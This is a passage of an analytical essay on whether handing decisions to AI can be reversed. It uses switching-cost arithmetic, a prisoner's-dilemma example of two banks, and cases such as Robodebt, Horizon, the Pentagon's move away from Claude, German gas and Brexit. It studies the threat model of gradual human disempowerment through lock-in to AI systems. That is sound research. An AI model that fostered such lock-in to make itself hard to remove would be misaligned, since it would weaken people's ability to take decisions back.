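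Their test also measures whether people could have been richer on another path, not whether they can reverse the one they took. A society might choose the most profitable path at every step and still end up unable to return important decisions to people, and some of its members might have accepted a lower income to keep that ability. Economists could count this ability as a benefit, but only if they could find out how much people value it.

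### Changing supplier and returning to people

A bank with an AI lending system faces one switching cost if it moves to another supplier's system and a different one if it puts loan officers back in charge.

Evidence on changing supplier comes from cloud computing, in which firms rent processing power and storage over the internet. In its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found that less than 1% of customers switch provider each year. It attributed this to the "egress fees" providers charge for moving data out, differences in how their services work, and the difficulty of transferring staff skills from one cloud to another.

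The CMA concluded that the barriers lock customers into their first choice, and that the two largest providers, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. The low switching rate could also mean that customers are satisfied, as many told the CMA about good products and innovation. Using several clouds at once is more common than switching, but large customers who do this still spend most of their cloud budget with one main provider.

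Some of these barriers are now falling. According to the CMA's *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026), Microsoft and AWS agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch, and to give them at least 180 days to do it. The CMA's own inquiry had recommended formal investigations of the two companies' cloud services, but its board decided not to prioritise them, the law firm Macfarlanes reports in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. The CMA acknowledged that it did not yet know how much the changes would help, and planned to review progress after six months.

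These figures cover cloud services, so they are only a rough guide to AI models. A bank may find it much easier to change the model behind its lending system than to change its cloud provider, because it can switch models without moving its records. It would still have to test the new model on old loan files and rewrite the instructions that worked with the previous one.

Even if a bank could switch AI suppliers in a weekend, it would be no closer to having officers who could judge a loan. Another bank may find it very hard to leave its supplier because no other software can read its records, yet still have officers who decide a tenth of its loans and could soon take on the rest.

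Being able to change AI supplier cheaply can even make a firm less likely to go back to people. Suppose the bank's AI system costs 16 a year more than officers would. Going back becomes worthwhile at 15, so the bank would gain 1 a year by doing so. Suppose it can instead move to a rival system that costs 8 a year less to run. The move costs 5, equivalent to 0.5 a year in interest, so the bank would gain 7.5 a year. It will change supplier, although its lending will still cost more than it would with officers.

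Changing AI suppliers may also benefit applicants if the new system makes fewer mistakes. But how often firms change suppliers does not show how easily they could do without one. Frequent switching might mean that competition keeps improving AI systems, giving firms fewer reasons to return decisions to people.

### Two banks that would both prefer officers

Even a bank that could afford to reverse its automation may keep it because of pressure from competitors. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to be strong because firms can copy an AI system for the price of computing, while each new employee needs training. They add that employers must pay social security contributions and follow labour laws when they hire people, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI.

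Two hypothetical banks, North and South, share a market. Each would earn $10 million a year if both kept human loan officers in charge of lending. Automated lending gives applicants faster answers, but its mistakes cost a bank $4 million a year more than it saves in wages. If only one bank automates, it also takes business worth $7 million a year from the slower one. The table shows each bank's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

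| | South keeps officers | South automates |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps officers | North 10, South 10 | North 3, South 13 |
| North automates | North 13, South 3 | North 6, South 6 |

If South keeps its officers, North earns 13 by automating and 10 by not automating. If South automates, North earns 6 by automating and 3 by not automating. North therefore earns more by automating whatever South does, and the same is true for South. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both banks automate and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if neither automated. Once both have automated, a bank that returns to officers sees its profit fall from 6 to 3 if the other does not return too.

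The trap exists only if the net cost of automation is above zero but below the $7 million of business that moves to the faster bank. If automation saved money overall, the banks would be right to adopt it, at least for their own profits. There are also at least three ways out of the trap.

Some customers may prefer that a person decides, which would limit how much business North loses by returning to officers alone. If only $3 million moved to the faster bank, North would earn $7 million by returning and $6 million by staying automated. Returning could also be more profitable if the remaining customers paid enough extra for a human decision. Owners of unusual businesses might pay extra because a standard system may misjudge them, but applicants who are short of money may need a careful decision most and be least able to pay for it.

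A regulator could require both banks to use officers. Each bank's profit would rise from 6 to 10, and neither would lose customers to the other. But the table omits the one-off cost of going back. At 10% interest, a gain of 4 a year justifies spending up to 40. Both banks should therefore welcome the rule if it arrives while officers are still available and going back costs 20, but oppose it if the cost has reached 60, even though the rule treats them equally. A regulator might still insist for the applicants' sake, but both banks would resist. The rule would also have to cover online and foreign lenders, or they could take the business. Hendrycks and colleagues expect successful use of AI to become a source of national strength, so governments may hesitate to bind their own firms when other countries do not.

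Delegation may also be unprofitable. If mistakes cost 9 a year more than automation saved, two automated banks would earn only 1 each. A bank that returned to officers while its rival stayed automated would earn 3, so either would switch back if doing so cost less than 20. Banks would therefore correct a loss this large without regulation, but not a moderate loss of 4, which is smaller than the business a bank would lose by switching back alone.

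Two banks might also avoid the trap because they compete in the same market every year. Suppose each keeps its officers as long as the other does, and automates permanently if the other automates. A bank that automated first would gain 3 for one year and then lose 4 every year afterwards, so it would lose overall at 10% interest. Such restraint is harder to maintain among fifty banks, or when a new lender can enter with no officers. An explicit agreement between the banks might also break competition law.

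Kulveit and colleagues use economic reasoning to argue that competitive pressure exists, but they do not measure it. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect of AI on their own firm's employment or productivity, so firms that held back were probably not yet at a large disadvantage. But most of the firms using AI probably used it for advice rather than to make decisions, so the survey is little evidence of how they would compete against a rival that had handed its decisions over to AI.

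Jedlička (2026) raises a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a philosophical critique of gradual scenarios. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that strengthens the shift towards AI, and ignore conflict and organised resistance that might slow or reverse it. In the example, customers who left an automated bank in protest would reduce the 7 that the trap depends on. Jedlička uses history to show that such reactions are plausible, but he doesn't estimate their size. He also includes lock-in among the social processes that could shape the outcome, so his argument doesn't rule out the trap.

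### What AI does to the cost of switching

AI may itself make switching cheaper, because much of the expense comes from rewriting software. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of changing cloud provider or using several, "at least to a degree". A report in July 2026 described an AI-assisted port of 535,496 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. The line count doesn't measure how well the new code works or how much checking it needed, but translating that much by hand in the same time would take a large team.

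If such projects become routine, a bank will have less reason to fear being locked into one supplier's software. Old code that staff are afraid to modify would also be less of an obstacle to change, including a return to decisions by loan officers, who need working software too.

Rebuilding a workforce is different from rewriting software. An old program is a complete record of what it does, even if nobody fully understands it. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, compare the results in minutes, and correct the differences. They can also divide the work among many agents and copy the finished program at almost no cost. A departed loan officer leaves no such record of her judgement. Her successor may wait years to learn whether a five-year loan was a good decision, and the bank has to train each new officer separately. It also has to find people who want a job it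 has already abolished once.

Suppose a bank would have to spend 150 to return to officers, with 30 going to software and 120 to recruiting and training people. If AI cuts the cost of the software work by 90%, the total falls only to 123, while the cost of changing suppliers would fall by the full 90% if that involved only software work. The return to officers would also be no faster if training takes two years and the bank can rebuild its software in that time.

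Cheaper software work also makes adoption easier. If the bank's original cost of switching to AI fell from 30 to 3, it would adopt AI for a lasting saving of $300 a year instead of $3,000. In the QWERTY story, too, changing machines became cheaper but retraining people did not. But typists practised every day and took their skill from one employer to the next, so manufacturers had to adapt to them. Loan officers stop practising once a bank automates, and the longer they are away from the work, the less reason anyone has to design a lending system around them.

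AI could also reduce the cost of training people. It might set trainees practice cases from old loan files, or give hints like the mathematics tutor in the study by Bastani and colleagues. But that tutor made little difference to exam results, so it's uncertain how much time such help would save. A bank returning to human loan officers because its lending system had a hidden bias would also need to make sure that system did not train the new officers.

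## What happened when firms and governments withdrew automated systems

Governments and firms have withdrawn automated systems many times, sometimes after years of use. Most well-documented withdrawals of public systems involved simple rules or older software, so they are weak evidence of how hard modern AI would be to remove. They are better evidence of how institutions respond to warnings and what makes a system hard to stop after someone decides to stop it.

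### A debt scheme that needed no replacement

Australia's government set up the Robodebt scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. The scheme would assume she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work, so she would appear to owe money.

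The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded that the method was inaccurate and unlawful. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry's findings by Australia's financial regulator, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

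From 2017, some people won appeals when tribunal members ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department neither challenged these rulings in court nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. Court cases with wider consequences ended the scheme. In November 2019, with a test case before the Federal Court and lawyers preparing a class action, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

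By then the government had wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). It agreed in November 2020 to repay the money with $112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. The often-quoted settlement figure of $1.2 billion also includes debts that the government cancelled before people paid them. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation.

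Stopping the system was easy once ministers had decided to do it, because the department had been billing people for money they did not owe and nobody lost a service when the bills ended. The department needed staff afterwards only to check debts properly. According to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, the government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations in 2023, at least in principle. InDaily Queensland reports that this meant more staff at the agency's benefits offices.

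### Software that branches could not do without

Horizon, the accounting software in Britain's post office branches, has been much harder to remove. The Post Office introduced it in 1999, and its faults made money appear to be missing from branch accounts. The Post Office made the people who ran the branches pay for these apparent losses, and courts wrongly convicted nearly 1,000 of them, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*. The magazine first exposed the problem in 2009.

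The Post Office stopped bringing prosecutions based on Horizon's figures in about 2015, and in 2019 the High Court found that earlier versions of Horizon had been unreliable. Together these ended the most damaging use of the figures, which was to decide whom the Post Office treated as a thief. But branches still relied on Horizon for their daily accounts in 2026, 17 years after the first reports of problems with it.

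The Post Office has spent more than £600 million extending its contract with Fujitsu, the Japanese company that runs Horizon, since it began looking for new suppliers in 2012, according to Asian Trader. It tried to move Horizon to a new cloud provider but met technical problems that it said it could not afford to solve, BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon* reports. It also tried to build its own replacement, due in March 2024 at a cost of £200 million. The projected cost rose to as much as £2 billion, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. While that project ran late, the Post Office budgeted £21 million for upgrades to address old technical problems in Horizon.

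TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reports that the Post Office gave up building its own system in 2025 and planned to spend £492 million on outside suppliers. About two thirds of that money pays a different company, the consultancy Accenture, to keep Horizon running as the first step in leaving it. The rest is for new till software. Its supplier, OneView Commerce (2026), announced in August 2026 that it had signed the contract and that branches would get the software in phases, on a timetable that planners were still working out.

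This is severe lock-in, and part of it came from the original contract. The Post Office did not own all the software it depended on, and Asian Trader reports that it bought some of the rights only in 2023, for £10 million. None of its plans would strictly be a reversal either, because branches would move from one computer system to another.

Keeping a faulty system was expensive too. By 30 September 2026, Horizon's victims had received about £1,731 million in redress, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is three and a half times the value of the two new contracts. Branch operators suffered much of the harm long before anyone compensated them, so for years the Post Office had little financial reason to consider it when deciding whether to keep Horizon.

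### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often a whole year's worth. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk. Officials examined the applications with high scores but received no explanation of the scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

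But the model was only one cause of the harm. Officials demanded the full benefit back over small mistakes, such as a missing signature, because they and the courts read the law as requiring it. The highest administrative court changed its reading only in October 2019. If the tax office had switched off the model in 2017, when the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of parents, officials would probably have picked out different families and treated them just as harshly.

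Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing for answers, and the tax office stopped using the model in 2020. That December a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned in January 2021. Some families had already lost their homes. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and compensation has cost billions of euros.

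The tax office could manage without risk scores because its officials still handled the cases. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal both continued for about three years after public warnings, and a lack of skilled staff does not seem to explain the delay in either case. Ministers and senior officials had defended the policies in public, and people with wrongful debts had to prove they owed nothing.

### Sixty-one cancelled public systems

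In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) at the Data Justice Lab in Britain identified 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They found the cases by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents.

| Stage at which public bodies stopped the system | Number |
|---|---|
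| After they had put it into use | 31 |
| Before any known use, through a ban or moratorium | 18 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| During development | 3 |

Only the 31 systems in the first row had definitely been in regular use. Many of the bans concerned facial recognition, and Redden and colleagues point out that some police forces may already have tried it through outside companies.

The most common reason for stopping a system was officials' doubt that it worked, which played a part in 31 of the 61 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society groups played a part in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Many cases had several causes. Critical official reviews contributed to 12 cancellations, nearly all of which also attracted critical media coverage.

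Outside pressure seems to matter especially once a system is in use. Of the 31 systems stopped at that stage, 18 ended because of official review or legal challenge, and 17 cancellations involved critical or investigative reporting. Redden and colleagues conclude that challenging a system already in place takes a great deal of work and money. An agency can do some of this work itself. The German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an independent review of PRECOBS, software that predicts where burglaries will happen, and the review informed its decision to drop the software.

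Cancelling an automated system reverses the shift to AI only if people take over its decisions. In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. A state review later found that about 93% of some 22,000 fully automated accusations were wrong. The state's unemployment agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone and had employees review them, but it kept using the software to administer claims. A list of abandoned software would miss this reversal, even though people took back the decisions that had caused the harm.

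Public bodies have continued to drop systems at an early stage. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that British ministers had abandoned at least six AI prototypes for the welfare system. These cases show that officials can reject a tool that disappoints them, but no one depended on the prototypes yet.

### Firms that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much emphasis on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

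Klarna kept its AI assistant and started its new recruitment with a small pilot, although news reports described the change as a U-turn. In November 2025 Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff, but it had an interest in impressing investors. If the estimate is roughly right, Klarna gave more of the work to AI while restoring customers' access to people. It reversed its policy of directing nearly everyone to a machine but kept most of the delegation.

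The Commonwealth Bank of Australia also brought people back without giving up automation. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had not considered all relevant business needs, and let the affected staff keep their jobs.

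The episode took about a month, partly because the affected workers had a union and most could carry on with their work. Rebuilding the team a year later would have been harder. The bank reversed the job cuts but kept using the bot, so the case is better evidence that firms can keep staff as a fallback than that they can give up an automated system.

McDonald's went further and fully withdrew an automated system from its American drive-throughs. In 2021 it began testing AI from IBM that took spoken orders, and the test grew to more than 100 restaurants. In June 2024 the company told those restaurants to switch the system off by 26 July. Employees went back to taking the orders, as employees in thousands of other McDonald's restaurants had done throughout. The reversal took about six weeks, but it ended only a trial in a small share of restaurants, and taking orders is quick to learn. McDonald's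 also said that it still expected to use voice ordering in the future.

Surveys suggest that many firms change their minds about replacing workers with AI, but most of these surveys come from companies that sell advice or software. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in 2025. It found that 39% had made employees redundant because of AI, and that 55% of these executives, or about 21% of everyone surveyed, thought they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. The headline figures don't show how many firms rehired anyone, and an executive may regret whom she dismissed, or how, without wanting to return the work to people.

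Another 2025 survey, by S&P Global Market Intelligence, covered about 1,000 people at firms in North America and Europe. It found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier, though many of these projects never got beyond a trial. The consultancy Gartner made a widely quoted prediction that, by 2027, half of the organisations expecting to make large cuts to their customer service staff because of AI would drop those plans. This is weaker evidence still, because it is a forecast about plans and the accompanying poll covered only 163 managers.

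### What happens when a chatbot disappears

Firms usually choose when to withdraw a system and tend to do so when they are ready. A sudden ban or breakdown is a better test of dependence because users have no time to prepare.

On Friday 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared the work of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code. The two groups had followed very similar patterns on the working days before the ban. The Italians' output fell by about half on the first two working days after the ban, then recovered.

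The programmers may have recovered quickly because ChatGPT had been available for only four months, which was not long enough for them to depend on it and lose their skills. But many may have regained access to ChatGPT, since the same study found that Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which examined the same ban with a larger sample, also notes that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code.

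The later study makes the first result look less certain. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on poor answers from ChatGPT. Losing an AI tool does not always make people less productive, and opposite effects on different users can cancel out in an average.

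ChatGPT outages have provided a similar test in finance. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) found that share trading in the United States fell during outages, especially in companies with recent news. Apparently some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. But a fall in trading over a few hours doesn't show that investors had lost the ability to judge companies without AI. They may have preferred to wait for ChatGPT to come back, which they could not have done if it had been withdrawn permanently. The fall in trading also didn't necessarily hurt them, since some of the trades may have been mistakes.

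### The Pentagon's move away from Claude

A withdrawal that began in 2026 involved deeper dependence. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. PBS reported that most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon had six months because the technology was already built into military systems.

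The order and the dispute are well documented because they led to lawsuits. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but that the department was free to choose another supplier (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain security risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The courts disagreed about the government's treatment of Anthropic, but neither ruling required the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

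It is less clear how smoothly the Pentagon replaced Claude. On 10 September Emil Michael, who oversees the department's technology, said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that work on Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use within Maven long after that. They said that staff had used it for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran until about a week before the department announced in October that it had stopped using Claude (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

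Michael had reason to present the change as a success, and some of those who contradicted him were anonymous contractors. The announcement came more than a month after the six-month deadline, which suggests that removing Claude was harder than the Pentagon had planned. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such models are "not just plug and play". Agencies with less at stake could act faster. FedScoop reported in March that Anthropic knew of six agencies that had already ended their contracts or stopped using its technology.

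The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from other companies, including OpenAI. The switch tested its dependence on one supplier, not on AI. Claude had sorted large amounts of information for analysts, and nobody proposed returning that work to people. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and his remedy was to use several.

### Why some systems are harder to remove

The time between a decision to remove a system and its actual removal varied enormously.

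| System | Time from decision to removal | What does the work now |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Almost none | Staff, using evidence of actual earnings |
| McDonald's order-taking AI | About six weeks | Restaurant employees |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Over seven months | Other companies' AI models |
| Horizon | Over 14 years since the search for suppliers began | Horizon, with new software on order |

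Australia's government could stop the averaging without replacing it. McDonald's had to keep taking orders, but it had employees who already knew how to take them. The Pentagon and the Post Office both needed another system to keep their work going. These cases fit the expectation that fallback capacity makes reversal quicker, but four cases can't establish it. They also differ in scale and urgency. The Pentagon had a presidential order and a choice of ready-made products, while the Post Office spent years trying to build its own system.

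Firms and governments sometimes took longer to decide to withdraw an automated system than to withdraw it. The clearest example is Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme. More skilled staff would not have ended it sooner. Similarly, a bank might keep all its loan officers practiced at assessing loans themselves and still let a faulty lending system run for years because its directors refuse to admit a mistake.

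Errors in the older systems were also relatively easy to prove. A payslip could show that Robodebt had got someone's earnings wrong, and engineers could trace faults in Horizon's accounts. A refused loan applicant would find it much harder to show that an AI model had misjudged whether she would repay. She would have no document that gives the right answer, and the model may rely on thousands of small patterns that nobody can explain. Courts and journalists may therefore be less effective against modern AI than they were against Robodebt.

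### The withdrawals that nobody records

Nearly all the public cases involved people who could say how a system had hurt them. Such people sue, talk to journalists and persuade politicians to act. A system that makes tolerable decisions while people lose the ability to make those decisions themselves creates no such victims, so people seldom press for its withdrawal and it seldom appears in a list of withdrawn systems.

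A list of withdrawn systems can be misleading. Suppose governments use 1,000 automated systems, of which 100 cause obvious harm and 900 work tolerably. Officials withdraw 40 of the harmful systems and nine of the tolerable ones, so 82% of the withdrawals involve obvious harm. Someone who read only about these 49 cases might conclude that governments usually remove harmful systems, although 60 of the 100 are still running. That reader would also learn almost nothing about whether governments could return the work of the remaining 891 tolerable systems to people if they wanted to.

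The survey by Redden and colleagues looked only for public cases, a limitation they partly acknowledge. Few governments published a register of the systems they used, so the 61 cancellations could be a tenth of all such systems or a hundredth. The survey also does not count failed attempts to cancel a system, which would be the best evidence of lock-in.

Some of the bias runs the other way, because the famous scandals could make reversal look harder than it usually is. A manager who quietly stops using an AI tool because her staff do better without it doesn't make the news either, and there may be thousands of small, easy reversals like this that no researcher has counted.

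Gradual disempowerment would depend mainly on systems that work well enough to keep. None of these cases tests whether an institution can give up such a system after its people have stopped doing the work themselves. The Post Office's reliance on Horizon comes closest, but it has never tried to run its branches without a computer system. The Pentagon had used Claude for less than two years when the order came, and it had other AI models available.

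## How gradual political and economic shifts have been undone

Most withdrawals of automated systems came within a few years of adoption. Governments and voters have also undone much older arrangements unrelated to AI. American counties have taken waste collection back from contractors, Germany stopped relying on Russian gas, Britain left the European Union, and dozens of countries have restored freedoms their rulers had taken away. How successful these reversals look depends heavily on what people count as a return and how long they wait to judge it.

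### Public services that came back in-house

In the late twentieth century, many American cities and counties began paying private firms to do work their own employees used to do, such as collecting waste. Local governments often take such services back, even after selling their trucks and dismissing their crews. Warner and Hefetz (2012), in *Insourcing and Outsourcing*, analysed surveys covering 67 local services and found that between 2002 and 2007 local governments took services back about as often as they contracted new ones out, up from about two thirds as often between 1992 and 1997.

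The International City/County Management Association, which ran the surveys, also asked managers in 2007 why they had taken services back. About six in ten mentioned poor quality, and about half said the contract had saved too little money.

Colbert County, in rural Alabama, had paid for private waste collection for nearly thirty years when it decided to bring the service in-house in September 2002, according to American City & County's *Taking back the trash*. A county commissioner blamed price rises of 4% or 5% over the years. At 4.5% a year, a bill of $100 grows to about $375 in thirty years. But American consumer prices rose by more than that over the same three decades, so the increases alone don't show that the contractor had become poor value.

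Colbert County could resume its own waste collection after thirty years because the skill had survived elsewhere. Other local governments still ran their own collections, anyone could buy a truck, and a new driver could learn the job quickly. Some cities have kept the skill themselves. In the late 1970s Phoenix, Arizona, divided its waste collection into districts and let its own crews bid against private firms. The crews lost the early bids but stayed in practice in the remaining districts, and by the late 1980s they had won back all the work.

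Warner and Hefetz's figures show equal numbers of services moving each way, which means that the overall share of contracted services held steady, not that most contracts end in a return. The surveys never asked directly whether a service had come back. The researchers compared a government's answers in one survey with its answers five years later, so a mistake in either survey can look like a change. Suppose 500 services are contracted, 500 are public, and nothing changes between the surveys, but 2% of the answers each time are wrong. The comparison would show about 20 services coming back and about 20 going out. Such errors tend to make the two flows look equal. But managers also gave reasons for taking services back, so at least some of the returns were real.

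### Germany's break with Russian gas

West Germany signed its first contract for Soviet gas in 1970, and deliveries began in 1973. By 2021, Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas, 34% of its oil and 26% of its coal, according to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023). Germany had no terminal where ships could unload liquefied gas.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued about whether to stop buying Russian energy. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemicals company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) recounts that the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, warned that whole branches of industry would have to shut down and called it irresponsible to rely on economists' mathematical models. Those economists, including Moll and Schularick, had estimated that a sudden stop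 would reduce Germany's output by 0.5% to 3%.

The two sides disagreed mainly about how easily firms could replace gas. Suppose gas accounts for 1.2% of the cost of everything a country produces, and the supply falls by 20%. If every product needs a fixed amount of gas, output falls by 20% too. If firms can replace some of the gas, a standard formula gives output as a share of its old level:

Y = (0.012 × g^ρ + 0.988)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

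Here g is the share of the gas that remains (0.8). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace gas with other inputs when gas becomes relatively expensive.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Fall in output | Price of gas compared with other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 20% | rises without limit |
| 0.05 | 3.1% | 87 times as high |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 9 times as high |
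| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.6 times as high |

Even a little substitution prevents most of the loss of output. But when substitution is hard, the price of gas has to rise enormously before firms and households use 20% less. Such a country might produce nearly as much as before and still become noticeably poorer, because it pays foreign suppliers far more for gas.

Russia reduced its gas deliveries in the summer of 2022 and stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Germany bought more gas from Norway, received liquefied gas through Dutch and Belgian ports, and opened its own first liquefied gas terminal that December. Some firms imported gas-intensive products, such as ammonia, instead of making them. Gas use fell by about 20%, yet Germany's economy grew by 2% in 2022, according to *The Power of Substitution*, Brookings' summary of a study it published. The economy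 shrank by 0.5% in the last quarter of 2022 and by 0.1% in the first quarter of 2023.

*How Germany Made It Through Winter Without Russian Gas* (Moll and colleagues, ECONtribute, 2023) concludes that substitution was much easier than industry had claimed, and that Germany could have withstood a cutoff of Russian gas from April 2022. The second claim is harder to check because Russian gas kept flowing for several months after April while Germany filled its storage, and the following winter was mild.

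Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the prediction was right but gives much of the credit to good policy. The models assume that high prices still reward people for using less gas, and a government can easily remove that reward by capping the price. Germany mostly avoided this mistake by subsidising 80% of each household's earlier gas use, so a family that used less still saved the full market price of the gas it didn't use.

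The costs look larger in figures other than GDP:

- The wholesale price of gas in Europe passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, compared with about €20 in a normal year before the crisis.
- German wages bought about 4% less in 2022 than in 2021, and the government set aside up to €200 billion to help households and firms with energy costs.
- Production in the industries that use the most energy fell by about a fifth during 2022 and stayed well below its old level for years. BASF closed an ammonia plant at its main site and announced 2,600 job cuts.

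Germany's economy also shrank in 2023 and 2024, though high interest rates and Chinese competition contributed. Hassan judged that the shock was major for BASF but not for the economy as a whole. That fits the first year well but is less certain for the longer term, because expensive gas can drive factories away slowly.

Germany's experience is also a poor example of a government correcting its own mistake. The German government had the authority to stop buying Russian gas but chose not to, and it was Russia's government that cut off the supply. Germany then replaced much of the Russian gas with gas from other suppliers, so it remained dependent on imports. Of every 100 units of gas that Germany used in 2021, 55 came from Russia. If it used 20 fewer units afterwards, it still had to find about 35 elsewhere.

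The rest of Europe moved more slowly. Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021 and still supplied about 19% in 2024. In January 2026, the EU adopted a law to end the remaining purchases by late 2027.

### Britain's exit from the European Union

Britain joined the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, in 1973. Over the next four decades it came to share decisions with other members on tariffs, product standards, farming and much else. In June 2016 voters narrowly chose to leave. Britain formally left in January 2020 and left the single market and customs union at the end of that year. The withdrawal process did not conclude until 2023, about seven years after the vote, according to NBER's *Measuring Brexit's Economic Toll on the United Kingdom*.

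Brexit was difficult partly because the British government had very few experienced trade negotiators in 2016. European officials had negotiated Britain's trade agreements since the 1970s. The skill was available abroad, so in 2017 the government hired a New Zealander, Crawford Falconer, as its chief adviser on trade negotiations and trained a new department around him.

Parliament also kept most EU rules. To avoid gaps in the law, it copied them into British law unchanged. In 2022 the government proposed that nearly all of these rules should lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to save them. Officials kept finding more rules, bringing the total to several thousand, and the government settled for ending about 600. It also planned to make manufacturers replace the EU's safety mark with a British one, but in 2023 it decided to accept the EU mark indefinitely for many products. Manufacturers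 who sold in both markets had little reason to want two marks. EU rules on goods still apply in Northern Ireland.

Parliament had therefore regained the right to change the rules, though it had left most of them in place. This is still a reversal, because a country can take back the power to decide and then make the same decisions, just as a loan officer who takes over from an AI system may approve the same loans.

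#### What leaving cost

*The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by the end of 2025 Brexit had reduced Britain's GDP by 6% to 8%, employment by 3% to 4%, productivity by 3% to 4%, and investment by 12% to 13%. An earlier version of the paper put the upper limit for investment at 18%. Nobody can observe how Britain would have done if it had voted to stay in the EU, so the paper uses data from other countries to simulate it. It also uses a regular survey of British firms to measure how Brexit affected them.

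The estimated loss from Brexit depends on which countries Britain is compared with. If Britain's output per person rose from 100 to 105 over the period while that of similar countries rose to 113 on average, Britain would be about 7% short. If an equally reasonable group averaged 109, the shortfall would be under 4%. Giving a lot of weight to the United States, which grew unusually fast, makes the loss from Brexit look larger. The economist Julian Jessop accepts that Brexit did some harm but thinks the NBER figures are almost entirely wrong (*What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*).

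China Daily (2025) reports that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, uses a figure of 4%. This is an assumption about long-run productivity, based on earlier studies of what happens when countries trade less, not a measurement of what had happened by 2025.

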